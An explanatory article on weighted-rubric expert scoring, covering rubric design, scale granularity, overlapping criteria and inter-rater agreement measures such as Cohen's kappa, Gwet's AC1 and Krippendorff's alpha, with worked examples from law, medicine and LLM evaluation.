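# Expert scoring with weighted rubrics: agreement between raters, weights, and the making of ground-truth scores

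## From expert judgements to a single score

Expert scoring with a weighted rubric turns several people's judgements of a piece of work into one number. A rubric is a written list of the things to look for in the work, with a way of marking each and a weight for its importance. Several experts apply the same rubric, and a formula combines their marks into a score, usually between 0 and 100. The method comes from education, where universities use it to mark research projects and clinical examinations. AI researchers have adopted it to grade what language models write. They often also use the score as "ground truth", the supposedly correct value against which they test both the models and the automated graders that stand in for human experts.

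An artefact is the work being judged, such as an essay, a legal memo or a chatbot's answer to a medical question. Raters are the people who score it. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores artefacts in place of a person.

### One memo, three raters

The full procedure has eight steps. Someone writes the rubric, several raters score each artefact, and the organisers check how far the raters agree. The organisers then multiply each score by its weight, add up the products, average the totals over the raters and rescale the average to a 0–100 scale. Finally, they declare the result the artefact's reference score.

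In a made-up example, three lawyers score a legal memo from 0 to 10 on three dimensions, meaning aspects of quality with a graded scale. The weights are 0.5 for correctness, 0.3 for reasoning and 0.2 for clarity.

| | Correctness (0.5) | Reasoning (0.3) | Clarity (0.2) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 9 | 6 | 10 | 8.3 |
| Rater B | 7 | 5 | 9 | 6.8 |
| Rater C | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7.7 |
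| Average | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7.6 |

The bottom row gives the panel's weighted score: 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 4.0 + 1.8 + 1.8 = 7.6 out of 10. Multiplying by ten gives a panel score of 76 out of 100, with no further rescaling needed because the scale starts at 0. Averaging the three totals in the right-hand column would give the same answer, because the procedure only involves adding and multiplying by fixed numbers. This no longer holds if a rater leaves a box empty.

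A reader who sees only the 76 can't tell that one lawyer's total was 68 and another's was 83, which is a good reason to check agreement before averaging. A weight of 0.5 also doesn't guarantee that correctness accounts for half of the differences between the memos' scores. If every memo in the batch scored 8 for correctness, that dimension would account for none of the differences, whatever its weight.

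Published studies tend to follow this outline with some changes. Mel and Noir (2025), in *Public Service Algorithm*, tested whether language models could pick out news stories that fit the values of European public broadcasters. Of the 30 editors they recruited, 27 took part. After a briefing, the editors rated 30 articles on four dimensions: diversity, in-depth analysis, forward-looking approach and cross-border relevance. Mel and Noir measured agreement on each dimension separately, leaving out editors who had rated too few articles, and used the editors' combined ratings as the benchmark for eight language models. They warned that a model that matches this benchmark matches a variable human consensus, "rather than a perfectly stable and universally agreed-upon truth".

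The evaluation in *Authoritative Textbook-Augmented Large Language Models for High-Altitude Public Health Medical Education* (2026) departs further from the outline. Sixteen experts from two hospitals formed two panels of eight. Each panel discussed a model's answer and agreed on a whole-number score from 0 to 10 for each of four dimensions. The researchers averaged the four scores with equal weights of 0.25, then averaged the two panels' results. Because each panel gave only its agreed scores, they could measure how far the panels differed, but not how far the members of each panel had differed before the discussion.

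Cut-offs can turn a score from 0 to 100 into a decision. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), a framework for auditing add-on skills for AI agents in medical research, the final score is 0.4 times a mark for the skill's specification and code plus 0.6 times the average mark for its outputs on test inputs. A skill that scores 85 or more counts as ready for production. Scores from 75 to 84 allow a limited release, scores from 60 to 74 allow a beta version, and lower scores mean rejection. By those thresholds, the panel's score of 76 would allow a limited release of the memo, while Rater B's 68 alone would allow only a beta version.

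### Graded dimensions, checklists and overall grades

The three lawyers had to decide how correct, how well reasoned and how clear the memo was. Many AI benchmarks instead use a checklist of criteria. Each criterion is a single statement that the rater marks as met or not met, and each carries points. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes the difference as one between asking "how much" and asking "whether".

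In *LEXRUBRIC*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built such checklists for 649 open-ended questions of Chinese law, with about 19 criteria per question. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the negative ones describe mistakes. One question concerns a car claimed by three creditors: a repairer who kept it over an unpaid bill (a lien), the holder of a registered mortgage, and someone who later took the car as a pledge. A model ranked them in the right order. It earned 8 points for putting the lien first, 8 for putting the mortgage ahead of the pledge, and 10 for stating the whole order clearly. It missed the points for citing Article 456 of the Civil Code and lost none under the negative criterion for getting the order wrong, so its total was 26. Since some questions offer more points than others, Chen and colleagues divide each total by the maximum available from the positive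 criteria. If that maximum were 40, the 26 points would become 65 out of 100.

With graded dimensions, experts exercise their judgement as they read the artefact, for example when deciding that a memo's reasoning deserves a 6. A checklist moves much of that judgement earlier, to when experts write the criteria and set the points, and leaves the rater with narrower decisions. A language model can then do much of the marking. In LexRubric, an LLM judge decides on every criterion, and three legal experts scored answers to a sample of 50 questions as a check. The rater always has to use some judgement, though. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that an answer "does not overstate certainty", which leaves the rater to decide what counts as overstating.

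Educational researchers call scoring by separate parts analytic. In holistic scoring, the rater gives the memo one overall grade, which is quicker and lets an expert take account of things that aren't on a list of criteria. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives three advantages of analytic scoring. Scoring each part separately reduces the risk that a rater's general impression influences every mark (the halo effect). Researchers can also use the separate marks to find the criteria on which raters disagree, and whoever produced the artefact can see what to improve.

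At the University of New South Wales, two examiners mark the research manuscript of each medical student on the honours programme. The university used a holistic scheme from 2016 to 2018 and an analytic one from 2019 to 2021. Yeo, Signorelli and colleagues (2024), in *A Retrospective Cohort Analysis Comparing Analytic and Holistic Marking Rubrics*, examined 325 manuscripts and found that the average gap between the two examiners fell from 6.6 marks to 3.5 under the analytic scheme. The share of manuscripts that needed a third examiner, because the first two were more than ten marks apart, fell from 18.7% to 6.8%. This is fairly good evidence for analytic marking, but other things may have changed between those years, and 180 of the 234 analytically marked manuscripts come from 2021 alone.

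In the same data, the correlation between the two examiners' marks was 0.24 under the holistic scheme and only 0.36 under the analytic one. A correlation of 1 would mean that the marks rose and fell perfectly together, and 0 that they were unrelated. One possible reason for the low correlations, according to Yeo and colleagues, is that examiners reach an overall verdict first and fill in the analytic grid afterwards to justify it.

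The choice of rubric can decide who passes an examination, even when the scores from different rubrics broadly agree. At Pusan National University in South Korea, professors scored each student performance with an overall grade from 0 to 4, an analytic rubric and a task checklist. For consultations with patients, the analytic rubric multiplied history taking by 40, physical examination by 30, patient education by 20 and attitude by 10. Yune, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Holistic rubric vs. analytic rubric for measuring clinical performance levels*, found that the three sets of consultation scores correlated at between 0.61 and 0.69. Pass and fail decisions matched less well. Students failed if they scored more than one standard deviation below the average, and of the 47 performances that failed on the checklist, 34 passed on the overall grade and 25 on the analytic rubric. The same professor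 filled in all three forms, which if anything should have made the results more similar. Yune and colleagues could not say which method was the most reliable.

### Why AI researchers took it up

Many tests of language models come with an answer key, such as the right option in a multiple-choice question or the tests that a computer program must pass. A request for legal advice has no such key. Two good memos may have almost no sentences in common, and a memo that closely resembles a reference answer may still get the decisive point wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch call such tasks non-verifiable, meaning that no program can check exactly whether a response succeeds. Earlier legal benchmarks mostly avoided this difficulty by asking for fixed labels, marked passages or standard answers, which makes scoring repeatable but covers little of what clients ask lawyers.

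Rubrics let researchers test open-ended work directly. *Xpertbench* (2026) has experts weight each checkpoint of a professional task from 1 to 10, and *LifeSearch* (2026) applies 4,014 weighted pass-or-fail criteria to research reports. The slightly older HealthBench uses point-valued criteria that physicians wrote for each query. When a task has several good answers, such as a request for a recommendation, the criteria in *LifeSearch* concern the depth of the comparison and the user's constraints, so different recommendations can all earn full marks.

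Developers also use rubric scores to train models, as the survey by Chen and colleagues describes. A flaw in a rubric can therefore affect what a model learns as well as where it ranks.

"Ground truth" is a strong name for a panel score. Open-ended work has no answer key, so the panel's score takes its place, and the most obvious way to check that score is to convene another panel. By contrast, anyone can check the key to an arithmetic test by redoing the sums.

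### True scores, reliability and validity

Test theory uses the equation X = T + E, where X is the score that an artefact receives, T is its true score and E is the error. The true score is the average that the artefact would get if endlessly many panels from the same pool of qualified raters scored it afresh with the same rubric. If the memo's true score is 73, the panel's 76 contains an error of +3. Nobody can observe the true score, so researchers have to estimate how large the errors tend to be, mainly from the disagreement among the raters they have.

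Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between artefacts. In the formula, it is the variance of T divided by the variance of X, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose the true scores of a batch of memos have a variance of 100 and the panel's errors have a variance of 25. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variance of the panel scores is the sum of the two, 125, and reliability is 100/125 = 0.8. The square root of the error variance, here 5 points, is the standard error of measurement, the typical distance between a panel score and the true score. With errors this large, a panel score of 76 is too close to a cut-off of 75 to establish which side of it the memo's true score is on.

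Reliability depends on the artefacts as well as on the raters. If the same panel scored memos that were much more alike, with a true variance of 25, reliability would drop to 25/50 = 0.5, even though the raters judged no worse than before. This may explain why the examiners in New South Wales were only a few marks apart on average, yet their marks hardly correlated. If most honours manuscripts are about equally good, small disagreements are enough to change their order.

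High reliability across raters means that other lawyers would give this memo about the same score. It is no evidence that the memo's author, whether a person or a language model, would score similarly on other memos, and that evidence is needed to conclude that the author is good at writing memos.

Validity, by contrast, is whether the score measures what people take it to measure, here the quality of the memo. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014) is the joint guidance of AERA, APA and NCME, the American professional bodies for educational research, psychology and educational measurement. It treats validity as a property of a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use, and advises against speaking of "the validity of the test". The memo's score of 76 might be good evidence that a supervising lawyer should prefer it to a draft that scored 55, but poor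 evidence that its author can advise clients alone. Chen and colleagues similarly warn that a high score on their legal benchmark does not show that a model is safe to use without supervision in high-stakes decisions.

Despite its name, the true score is only the long-run average of a procedure, so it includes any error that every panel makes. Suppose the memo relies on a precedent that a court overturned last month, and none of the lawyers in the pool has heard the news. Every panel will score correctness at about 8, and reliability will look excellent even though the score is far too high. The same happens when all raters favour long answers, or when the rubric leaves out something clients need, because errors that all raters share don't show up as disagreement. Reliability is therefore necessary for scores to track quality closely, but it is not sufficient. To check whether reliable scores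 track quality, researchers need evidence from outside the panel, such as whether a court accepts the memo's argument.

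## How the rubric is built: dimensions, scales and descriptions of each level

When one lawyer gives a memo 5 for reasoning and another gives it 7, they may disagree about the memo. They may also have different ideas of what "reasoning" covers or how good a 7 has to be. A well-written rubric can make sure that both lawyers judge the same thing on the same scale, though they may still disagree about the memo itself.

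### Defining a dimension and its levels

A dimension needs a definition of what counts and what doesn't, and level descriptions, which are short accounts of what the work looks like at particular scores. Rao and Callison-Burch take three principles for writing these from educational measurement. Each part of a rubric should measure one thing, describe its levels by features a rater can observe, and match the quality being assessed. They add that their software can't check whether a rubric follows these principles, so whoever writes the rubric has to.

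Here is a bad version of the reasoning dimension for the legal memo: "Reasoning (0–10): Is the argument strong, thorough and well expressed? 0 = very poor, 5 = average, 10 = excellent." It mixes three qualities, and one of them, good expression, also belongs under clarity. The labels don't help much, because "average" depends on which memos a rater has read. Labels like these are common. For example, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a template for chatbot answers that had five bands from "Poor" to "Excellent" but didn't explain how they differ.

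A better version would define reasoning as how well the memo gets from the law to advice on this client's facts. It would tell raters to ignore mistakes about what the law is, which count under correctness, and awkward prose, which counts under clarity. Then it would describe some of the levels:

| Score | What the memo does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives a conclusion without reasons |
| 3 | States relevant rules but doesn't apply them to the client's facts |
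| 6 | Applies the rules to the facts but leaves out the other side's best argument |
| 10 | Applies the rules to the facts and answers the other side's best argument |

Raters use the intermediate numbers for memos that fall between two descriptions. A lawyer who gives a 7 is now claiming that the memo at least touches on the opposing argument, and a colleague can check this by looking for the passage. The spacing of the numbers also matters, because the organisers will later average and add them. In this table, answering the other side's best argument is worth four points and applying the rules to the facts is worth three.

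Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, print a real rubric with both good and bad descriptions. Four physics instructors used it to mark ten handwritten answers to an exam problem about a stone thrown from a library roof. They scored six skills from 0 to 3, including these two (descriptions shortened):

| Score | Constant acceleration | Mathematical procedures |
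|---|---|---|
| 3 | Uses gravity downward and no horizontal acceleration throughout | Clear working throughout, no errors |
| 2 | Does so in some parts of the problem only | Mostly clear working, one or more errors |
| 1 | Tries to use acceleration but gets the components wrong | Little or no working to follow |
| 0 | Makes no use of acceleration | Did not attempt the problem |

Tang and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which compares the differences between artefacts with the disagreement among raters and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The instructors reached 0.93 on constant acceleration but only 0.41 on mathematical procedures. The level descriptions for mathematical procedures combine clarity with accuracy, so an answer with untidy working but no errors doesn't fit any level.

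That can't be the whole explanation, because agreement was almost as low, at 0.44, on whether students identified the physical principles they were using, which is a single quality. The instructors had to decide whether a student's statement of the principle was "clear", and they may have set different standards. Or most of the ten students may have done about equally well on these skills, which lowers an ICC, as it did for the honours manuscripts.

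More detailed instructions don't always help LLM judges. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter*, asked ten models to rate how toxic or how positive sentences were. Some instructions were minimal, while the longest included level descriptions, scoring principles and more examples. On a measure where 1 is perfect, agreement with the average human rating rose from 0.910 to 0.941 for toxicity and stayed at about 0.96 for sentiment. Sentiment may have needed little explanation, since the human raters agreed more closely on it than on toxicity. The toxicity gain may not come from the level descriptions, because the longest instructions also added principles and examples.

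### Graded scales and yes-or-no criteria

A specific yes-or-no criterion can leave the rater very little to decide. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the criterion "include all relevant clinical facts" with one that requires advice on the right dose of acetaminophen for a user who weighs 50 kg. A rater needs wide medical knowledge to apply the first, but can check the second by reading the answer.

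*A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes how Google researchers tested this approach on chatbot answers about metabolic health, which includes diabetes, cardiovascular disease and obesity. The researchers started with Likert questions, which raters answer on a scale of several ordered points, and broke them into a larger set of yes-or-no questions called a Precise Boolean rubric. People took too long to complete the full set, so the researchers also made an adaptive version that keeps only the questions relevant to a particular query and answer. Three medical experts decided by majority vote which questions were relevant. Google's model Gemini did this automatically with 77% accuracy.

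Raters agreed significantly more, as measured by ICC, on the yes-or-no questions than on the Likert scales. The adaptive version kept the higher agreement and took about half as long as the Likert questions, for both experts and non-experts. Agreement was no worse when Gemini chose the questions, despite its mistakes.

The researchers also checked whether the rubrics could detect a worse answer. For 141 people with metabolic conditions, they had a language model answer health questions twice, once with the person's full data and once without key biomarkers and with an instruction not to use personal data. An automated judge consistently scored the full-data answers higher when it used the yes-or-no questions. With the Likert scales, the difference was smaller and less consistent.

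This is good evidence that the new rubric was better than the old one, but weaker evidence that yes-or-no answers were the reason. The researchers changed the format and narrowed the questions at the same time, and narrower questions might have improved agreement even with five possible answers. The biomarker test also suits a rubric with specific questions about personal data. Metwally and McDuff accept that the finer distinctions of a Likert scale are sometimes useful.

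The physics instructors saw a similar improvement. After the first round, they replaced the 0–3 descriptions with a 20-point checklist of particular steps in each part of the problem, then marked ten new answers. The ICC for total scores rose from 0.88 to 0.94, and for middling answers, where partial credit is hardest to judge, it rose from 0.28 to 0.89. But the first figure for middling answers comes from just three students. The instructors also had more practice by the second round, and all four gave full marks to three of the new answers. The first-round data also include a total of 20 from one instructor for one student, although the maximum was 18.

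In medical education, where examiners have used both checklists and rating scales for decades, the results conflict. *Reliability of Observational Assessment Methods for Outcome-based Assessment of Surgical Skill* (Groenier, Brummer and colleagues) reviewed 247 publications and found that yes-or-no checklists reached an agreement of 0.90, a common standard for high-stakes decisions, more often than rating scales did. However, many of the publications used statistics that show only whether two raters' scores rise and fall together, and only 14 gave enough information for the reviewers to pool their results.

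In some individual studies, however, checklists were less reliable than other formats. *A validated high-fidelity synthetic model for internal mammary vessel preparation*, a study of surgical training, reports an ICC of 0.575 for two experts using a task checklist and 0.820 for the same experts using a graded scale. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, the checklist was the least reliable of three formats, even though its items were specific to each case.

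One possible reason is that yes-or-no scoring exaggerates disagreements about borderline work. Suppose two examiners think a trainee has roughly half-completed a step. On a scale from 0 to 10 they might give 5 and 6, but on a checklist one might tick the box and the other leave it empty. A checklist can use a scale instead. The one in *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of heart ultrasound, used a five-point scale for each item. This checklist was more reliable than an overall rating, and both methods separated the 45 doctors by experience.

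Listing specific things to look for and limiting the answers to yes or no are separate choices, and the evidence for the first is stronger. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend yes-or-no criteria where there is a defensible threshold, and graded levels where the gradations are meaningful. For example, a memo either names the correct filing deadline or doesn't, but it can answer the other side's argument more or less well.

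### How many points a scale needs

A scale with too few points adds error by forcing raters to round. Suppose each rater judges a memo on a scale from 0 to 100, with a typical error of 10 points, and then rounds to the nearest available score. If those scores are s points apart, the total error is about √(10² + s²/12). This gives an error of 11.5 points for whole numbers from 0 to 5 (where s is 20), 10.4 for 0 to 10, and 10.0 for 0 to 100. By this calculation, going from six options to eleven reduces the error a little, but there is almost no further gain from going to 101.

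The calculation assumes that people use the whole scale. If a panel only gives scores of 60, 70, 80 or 90, its 0–100 scale effectively has four points. Rao and Callison-Burch note that LLM judges can also repeatedly give a single score, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and use whole numbers even when the instructions request decimals.

Li and colleagues cite Preston and Colman (2000), Dawes (2008) and Lozano and colleagues (2008) as evidence that the choice of scale can affect reliability and raters' behavior. They also cite studies in which people judged computer-generated language more consistently on fine scales than on coarse or yes-or-no ones. These studies conflict with the Google result, unless Google's improvement came from its narrower questions.

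In their own experiment, Li and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six LLM judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. The tasks included judging chatbot answers, summaries, moral choices, toxic language and the similarity of two sentences. Every rater scored every item on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and the students used the different scales in sessions about a week or more apart. In the table below, the first two columns give the ICC for each group's average score, and the last compares the two averages.

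| Scale | 12 students | 6 LLM judges | Students against LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

For human raters, the differences between scales are small. An average over 12 people is bound to be fairly reliable, but a single student's ICC, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.65 on the 0–5 scale, 0.57 on 0–10 and 0.63 on 0–100. If longer scales were harder to use, the ICC should have been lowest on 0–100, not 0–10. The drop on 0–10 comes mainly from the six men, whose ICC was 0.836 on that scale and about 0.90 on the other two. The six women's ICC was 0.932 on 0–10 and 0.933 on 0–5. One or two men with unusual scoring habits could account for the drop.

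The experiment also can't show how many options raters should have, because they could give fractional scores, such as 3.7 out of 5, on every scale. Li and colleagues allowed this deliberately, to study the effect of the range alone.

The results for LLM judges are more worrying. If a model scored each item consistently, its scores on the three scales should match once converted to the same range. For toxic language they nearly did, with an average ICC of 0.949 across scales. For chatbot answers the average was 0.740, and for one small model, Mistral 7B, it was 0.479. Two studies that use different scales may therefore get different results from the same judge.

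The paper's main finding is that LLM judges' scores come closest to people's scores on the 0–5 scale. This was true for four of the six benchmarks, but 0–100 did better for sentence similarity and 0–10 did better for chatbot answers. The overall lead of 0–5 over 0–100 was only 0.013.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a slight advantage for finer scales. Their ten judges missed the average human rating by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale when they used scales of 0–1 (with decimals) or 0–100, and by 0.55 when they used 1–7 or −3 to 3. Part of the larger error came from the −3 to 3 scale, on which the judges rated sentences as too toxic, probably because they took 0 to mean "neutral" rather than the midpoint between harmless and extremely toxic. The human raters only used 1–7, so the experiment doesn't show which scale suits people. The two studies give little reason to prefer 0–5 in general.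 They do support testing an LLM judge on the scale it will actually use.

### When one fault counts twice

A single fault can lower the score on more than one dimension, which gives it more weight than the rubric's designers chose. Suppose the legal memo relies on a case that a higher court has overturned, and a rater takes two points off correctness. Correctness has a weight of 0.5, so the total falls by 1 point out of 10. If the rater also takes two points off reasoning, which has a weight of 0.3, because the argument relies on bad law, the total falls by another 0.6. The mistake then lowers the total by 1.6 points, as much as if it had been counted only under correctness with a weight of 0.8. Raters will also disagree if only some of them count the mistake twice.

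On the physics checklist, students earn points for largely the same knowledge under two headings, which together carry 8 of the 20 points. Under "physics knowledge", they earn points for using equations with constant vertical acceleration and constant horizontal velocity. Under a separate heading for identifying principles, they earn points for recognising that vertical acceleration equals gravity and horizontal acceleration is zero. Students can also earn credit under two headings for working out whether the stone lands in the reflecting pool.

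The Chinese legal question about the car has a similar structure. A model that wrongly puts the mortgage ahead of the repairer's lien loses the points for placing the lien first and the points for the full order, and also incurs the penalty for a wrong order. The experts may well have wanted to penalize that mistake heavily. If so, a single criterion worth more points would have made that choice explicit.

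Overlapping criteria can also give the worse answer a higher score. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the better of two answers explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours. The less informative answer scores higher because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria, which all count equally.

Researchers sometimes look for overlap between dimensions by checking whether their scores rise and fall together. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports correlations of 0.45 to 0.74 among five criteria meant to be distinct, across 210 attempts. The paper concludes that the rubric probably measures two or three underlying qualities, though each of the five criteria still contributed to the decision on whether to accept the work.

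A high correlation between two dimensions doesn't prove that the rubric penalizes the same mistake twice, since a capable agent may both handle data well and carry out the analysis correctly. A more direct test is to take a known mistake and count how many of the rubric's scores it would lower. The rubric's author can then assign the mistake to one dimension and tell raters to ignore it elsewhere, as in the improved definition of reasoning above.

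### What narrow criteria leave out

Raters can check narrow criteria quickly and often agree on them. But a memo can cite the leading case, state the deadline and mention the opposing argument, and still bury the one point the client needs to know. Another memo might contain an excellent argument that nobody thought to include in the rubric, and get no credit for it.

Medical educators have argued for years about whether to use standardised assessment or experts' overall judgement. In *#KeyLIMEPodcast 86*, Sherbino says that standardised assessment improves reliability but draws attention to superficial features, while overall judgement leaves more room for bias. *A review of instruments for assessing complex vocational competence* cites the view that assessors can judge complex competence only by looking at a performance as a whole.

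The emergency care study gives this argument some support. The 144 trainees also took a written knowledge test, and their results correlated at 0.27 with examiners' overall ratings and at 0.14 with checklist scores. Both correlations are weak, and a written test is an imperfect measure of skill in an emergency. Still, if the checklist captured more of what good doctors do, its scores should have correlated with the test results at least as strongly as the overall ratings did.

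Skalnes and colleagues found a related problem in rubrics for AI. They took 105 health questions from HealthBench, together with the experts' criteria, and had three language models write their own criteria for the same questions. GPT-5.6 Terra then edited its answers to pass every criterion in one of the rubrics. When the answers passed the criteria written by Qwen3.8-27B, a small model, their scores on the experts' rubrics didn't improve. Criteria from the stronger Opus 5 led to a small improvement. Edits that made answers fail one rubric usually lowered their scores on the other substantially. The rubrics were more useful for detecting damage than for identifying what would make an answer good, so an AI developer who used the generated criteria as a target could easily mistake a higher score for a better answer.

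One compromise is to use narrow criteria for what every good answer needs and a broad graded dimension for the rest, such as whether a senior lawyer would send the memo to the client. Raters will probably agree less on the broad dimension, but they can score it quickly. As *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* points out, a quicker rating leaves time for more raters and more cases, which makes the average more reliable.

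## How agreement between raters is measured

Raters can agree in several ways. Two lawyers scoring the same memos might give them identical scores, similar scores, or quite different scores that still rank the memos in the same order. Statisticians have measures for each kind of agreement, and the choice of measure can determine whether a panel's agreement looks excellent or poor.

In this made-up example, three lawyers each give four memos an overall score from 0 to 10.

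| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo 1 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Memo 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Memo 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Memo 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Average | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

No lawyer scored any memo above memo 1 or below memo 3, so the lawyers roughly agree on the order. But Rater A is generous and Rater C is severe, and their average scores are two points apart. Depending on the statistic, agreement in this table ranges from −0.22 to 0.875, where 1 is perfect.

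### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the number of pairs of ratings that match, divided by the total number of pairs. Three raters make three pairs for each memo, so the table has 12 pairs. None of them match, so agreement is 0%. If scores within one point count as a match, agreement is 50%.

Percent agreement is easy to understand and works for any set of categories, but it doesn't account for agreement by chance. Two raters who toss a coin for every yes-or-no criterion will agree half the time. On a scale from 1 to 5, two raters who pick numbers at random will be within one point of each other 52% of the time.

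Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, is meant to correct for chance agreement between two raters who sort the same artefacts into unordered categories. The formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The calculation of pₑ assumes that each rater assigns categories at random, using each one as often as they actually did. Kappa is 0 if the raters agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often.

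Kappa can be low even when raters agree on almost everything. Suppose two lawyers check 100 memos against one criterion, such as whether the memo states the filing deadline. The table shows two made-up batches. About half the memos in the mixed batch meet the criterion, and nearly all in the lopsided batch do.

| | Mixed batch | Lopsided batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both lawyers say "met" | 45 | 88 |
| Both say "not met" | 45 | 2 |
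| Only the first says "met" | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says "met" | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement in kappa | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

In the mixed batch, each lawyer says "met" for 50 memos, so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and kappa is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. In the lopsided batch, each says "met" for 93 memos. Chance agreement is then 0.93² + 0.07² = 0.87, only slightly below the observed agreement of 0.90. Kappa falls to 0.23, although the lawyers disagree about ten memos in both batches.

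Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters scored 14 AI models that analyse data about the Earth's surface. They agreed on 13 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, but kappa was 0.00 both times. With 13 matches, the formula gives zero if one rater gives every model the same score. With 14 matches and only one score used, it gives zero divided by zero, so the second 0.00 must be a value assigned by convention.

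Kappa also becomes erratic when most ratings fall in a single category. Chance agreement is then almost equal to observed agreement, so small changes in either can move kappa over a wide range, even below zero. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) tests a system that extracts legal reasoning from court judgments, and its two annotators gave most of their quality ratings in one category. But on a count whose values were well spread out, a form of kappa that gives credit for near misses reached 0.91.

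### Gwet's response to the paradox

Kilem Gwet's coefficient AC1, proposed in 2001, has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement differently. For a yes-or-no criterion, pₑ is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of artefacts that the raters mark as "met". In the lopsided batch this is 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.13, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.13)/(1 − 0.13) = 0.89. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement measures for language data, describes a version for ordered scales, AC2, which gives partial credit for near misses.

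Statisticians disagree about whether kappa needed fixing. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023), Gwet objects that kappa uses all the ratings to calculate chance agreement, as if the raters had assigned them all at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is always hard to achieve when the things being rated are very similar. On their view, kappa is low in the lopsided batch because the lawyers have given little evidence that they can tell the two kinds of memo apart.

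*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. They recommend AC1 when samples are small and one category dominates. The paper also cites Vach and Gerke, who warn that AC1 is not a direct substitute for kappa, because it uses a different model of chance and so estimates a different quantity.

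The better coefficient depends on what the organisers want to know. In the lopsided batch, at least one lawyer said "not met" for 12 memos, but both said so for only two. If the criterion exists to catch a rare but dangerous mistake, that is poor agreement, and the kappa of 0.23 reflects it. If the criterion is one of twenty that add a few points each, ten disagreements in 100 memos will have little effect on the totals, and the AC1 of 0.89 is a better summary. AC1 adds little to the raw figure of 90% here because its correction for chance is so small. Publishing the four counts in the table would let readers judge for themselves.

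### Weighted kappa and near misses

Cohen's kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. That makes sense for unordered categories, such as areas of law, but not for scores. Raters A and B never gave a memo the same score, so their kappa is negative (−0.33). If they had been five points apart each time, with the same chance agreement, it would still be −0.33.

Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with its size. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average observed penalty to the average penalty expected by chance. Linear weights use the distance between two scores as the penalty, and quadratic weights use the distance squared. With quadratic weights, one gap of four points therefore adds as much penalty as 16 gaps of one point.

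For Raters A and B, the observed gaps are 2, 1, 2 and 1. With linear weights, the average penalty is 1.5. Pairing their scores at random would also give an average of 1.5, so weighted kappa is 0. With quadratic weights, the observed average is 2.5 and the chance average is 4, so weighted kappa is 1 − 2.5/4 = 0.38. A reader who sees only "weighted kappa" can't tell whether the weights are linear or quadratic.

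Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, notes that quadratic weighted kappa is an estimate of the ICC, the statistic that most of the rubric studies above reported. The paradox also affects weighted kappa, because it still depends on how often the raters use each score.

### Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Panels usually have more than two raters. Researchers can calculate kappa for every pair and average the results, or they can use a coefficient that handles the whole panel.

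Fleiss' kappa is the usual choice for unordered categories. It needs the same number of ratings for every artefact, but they don't have to come from the same people. Observed agreement is the share of pairs of raters who match, averaged over the artefacts. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all the ratings. In the table of memos, the lawyers gave three 7s, three 6s, two 5s and one each of 9, 8, 4 and 2. Chance agreement is therefore (9 + 9 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/144 = 0.18, observed agreement is 0, and Fleiss' kappa is −0.18/0.82 = −0.22. Fleiss' kappa is a poor choice for a 0–10 scale because it treats the numbers as labels, so a 7 and an 8 disagree as much as a 2 and a 9. It is also subject to the paradox when one category dominates.

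Krippendorff's alpha, which comes from the study of texts and media, is calculated from disagreement instead. The formula is α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same artefact and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the whole data set. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. For numbers with equal spacing (interval data), it is the squared difference. For ordered categories (ordinal data), it depends on how many ratings lie between the two categories. For unordered categories, every mismatch counts equally, and alpha is close to Fleiss' kappa.

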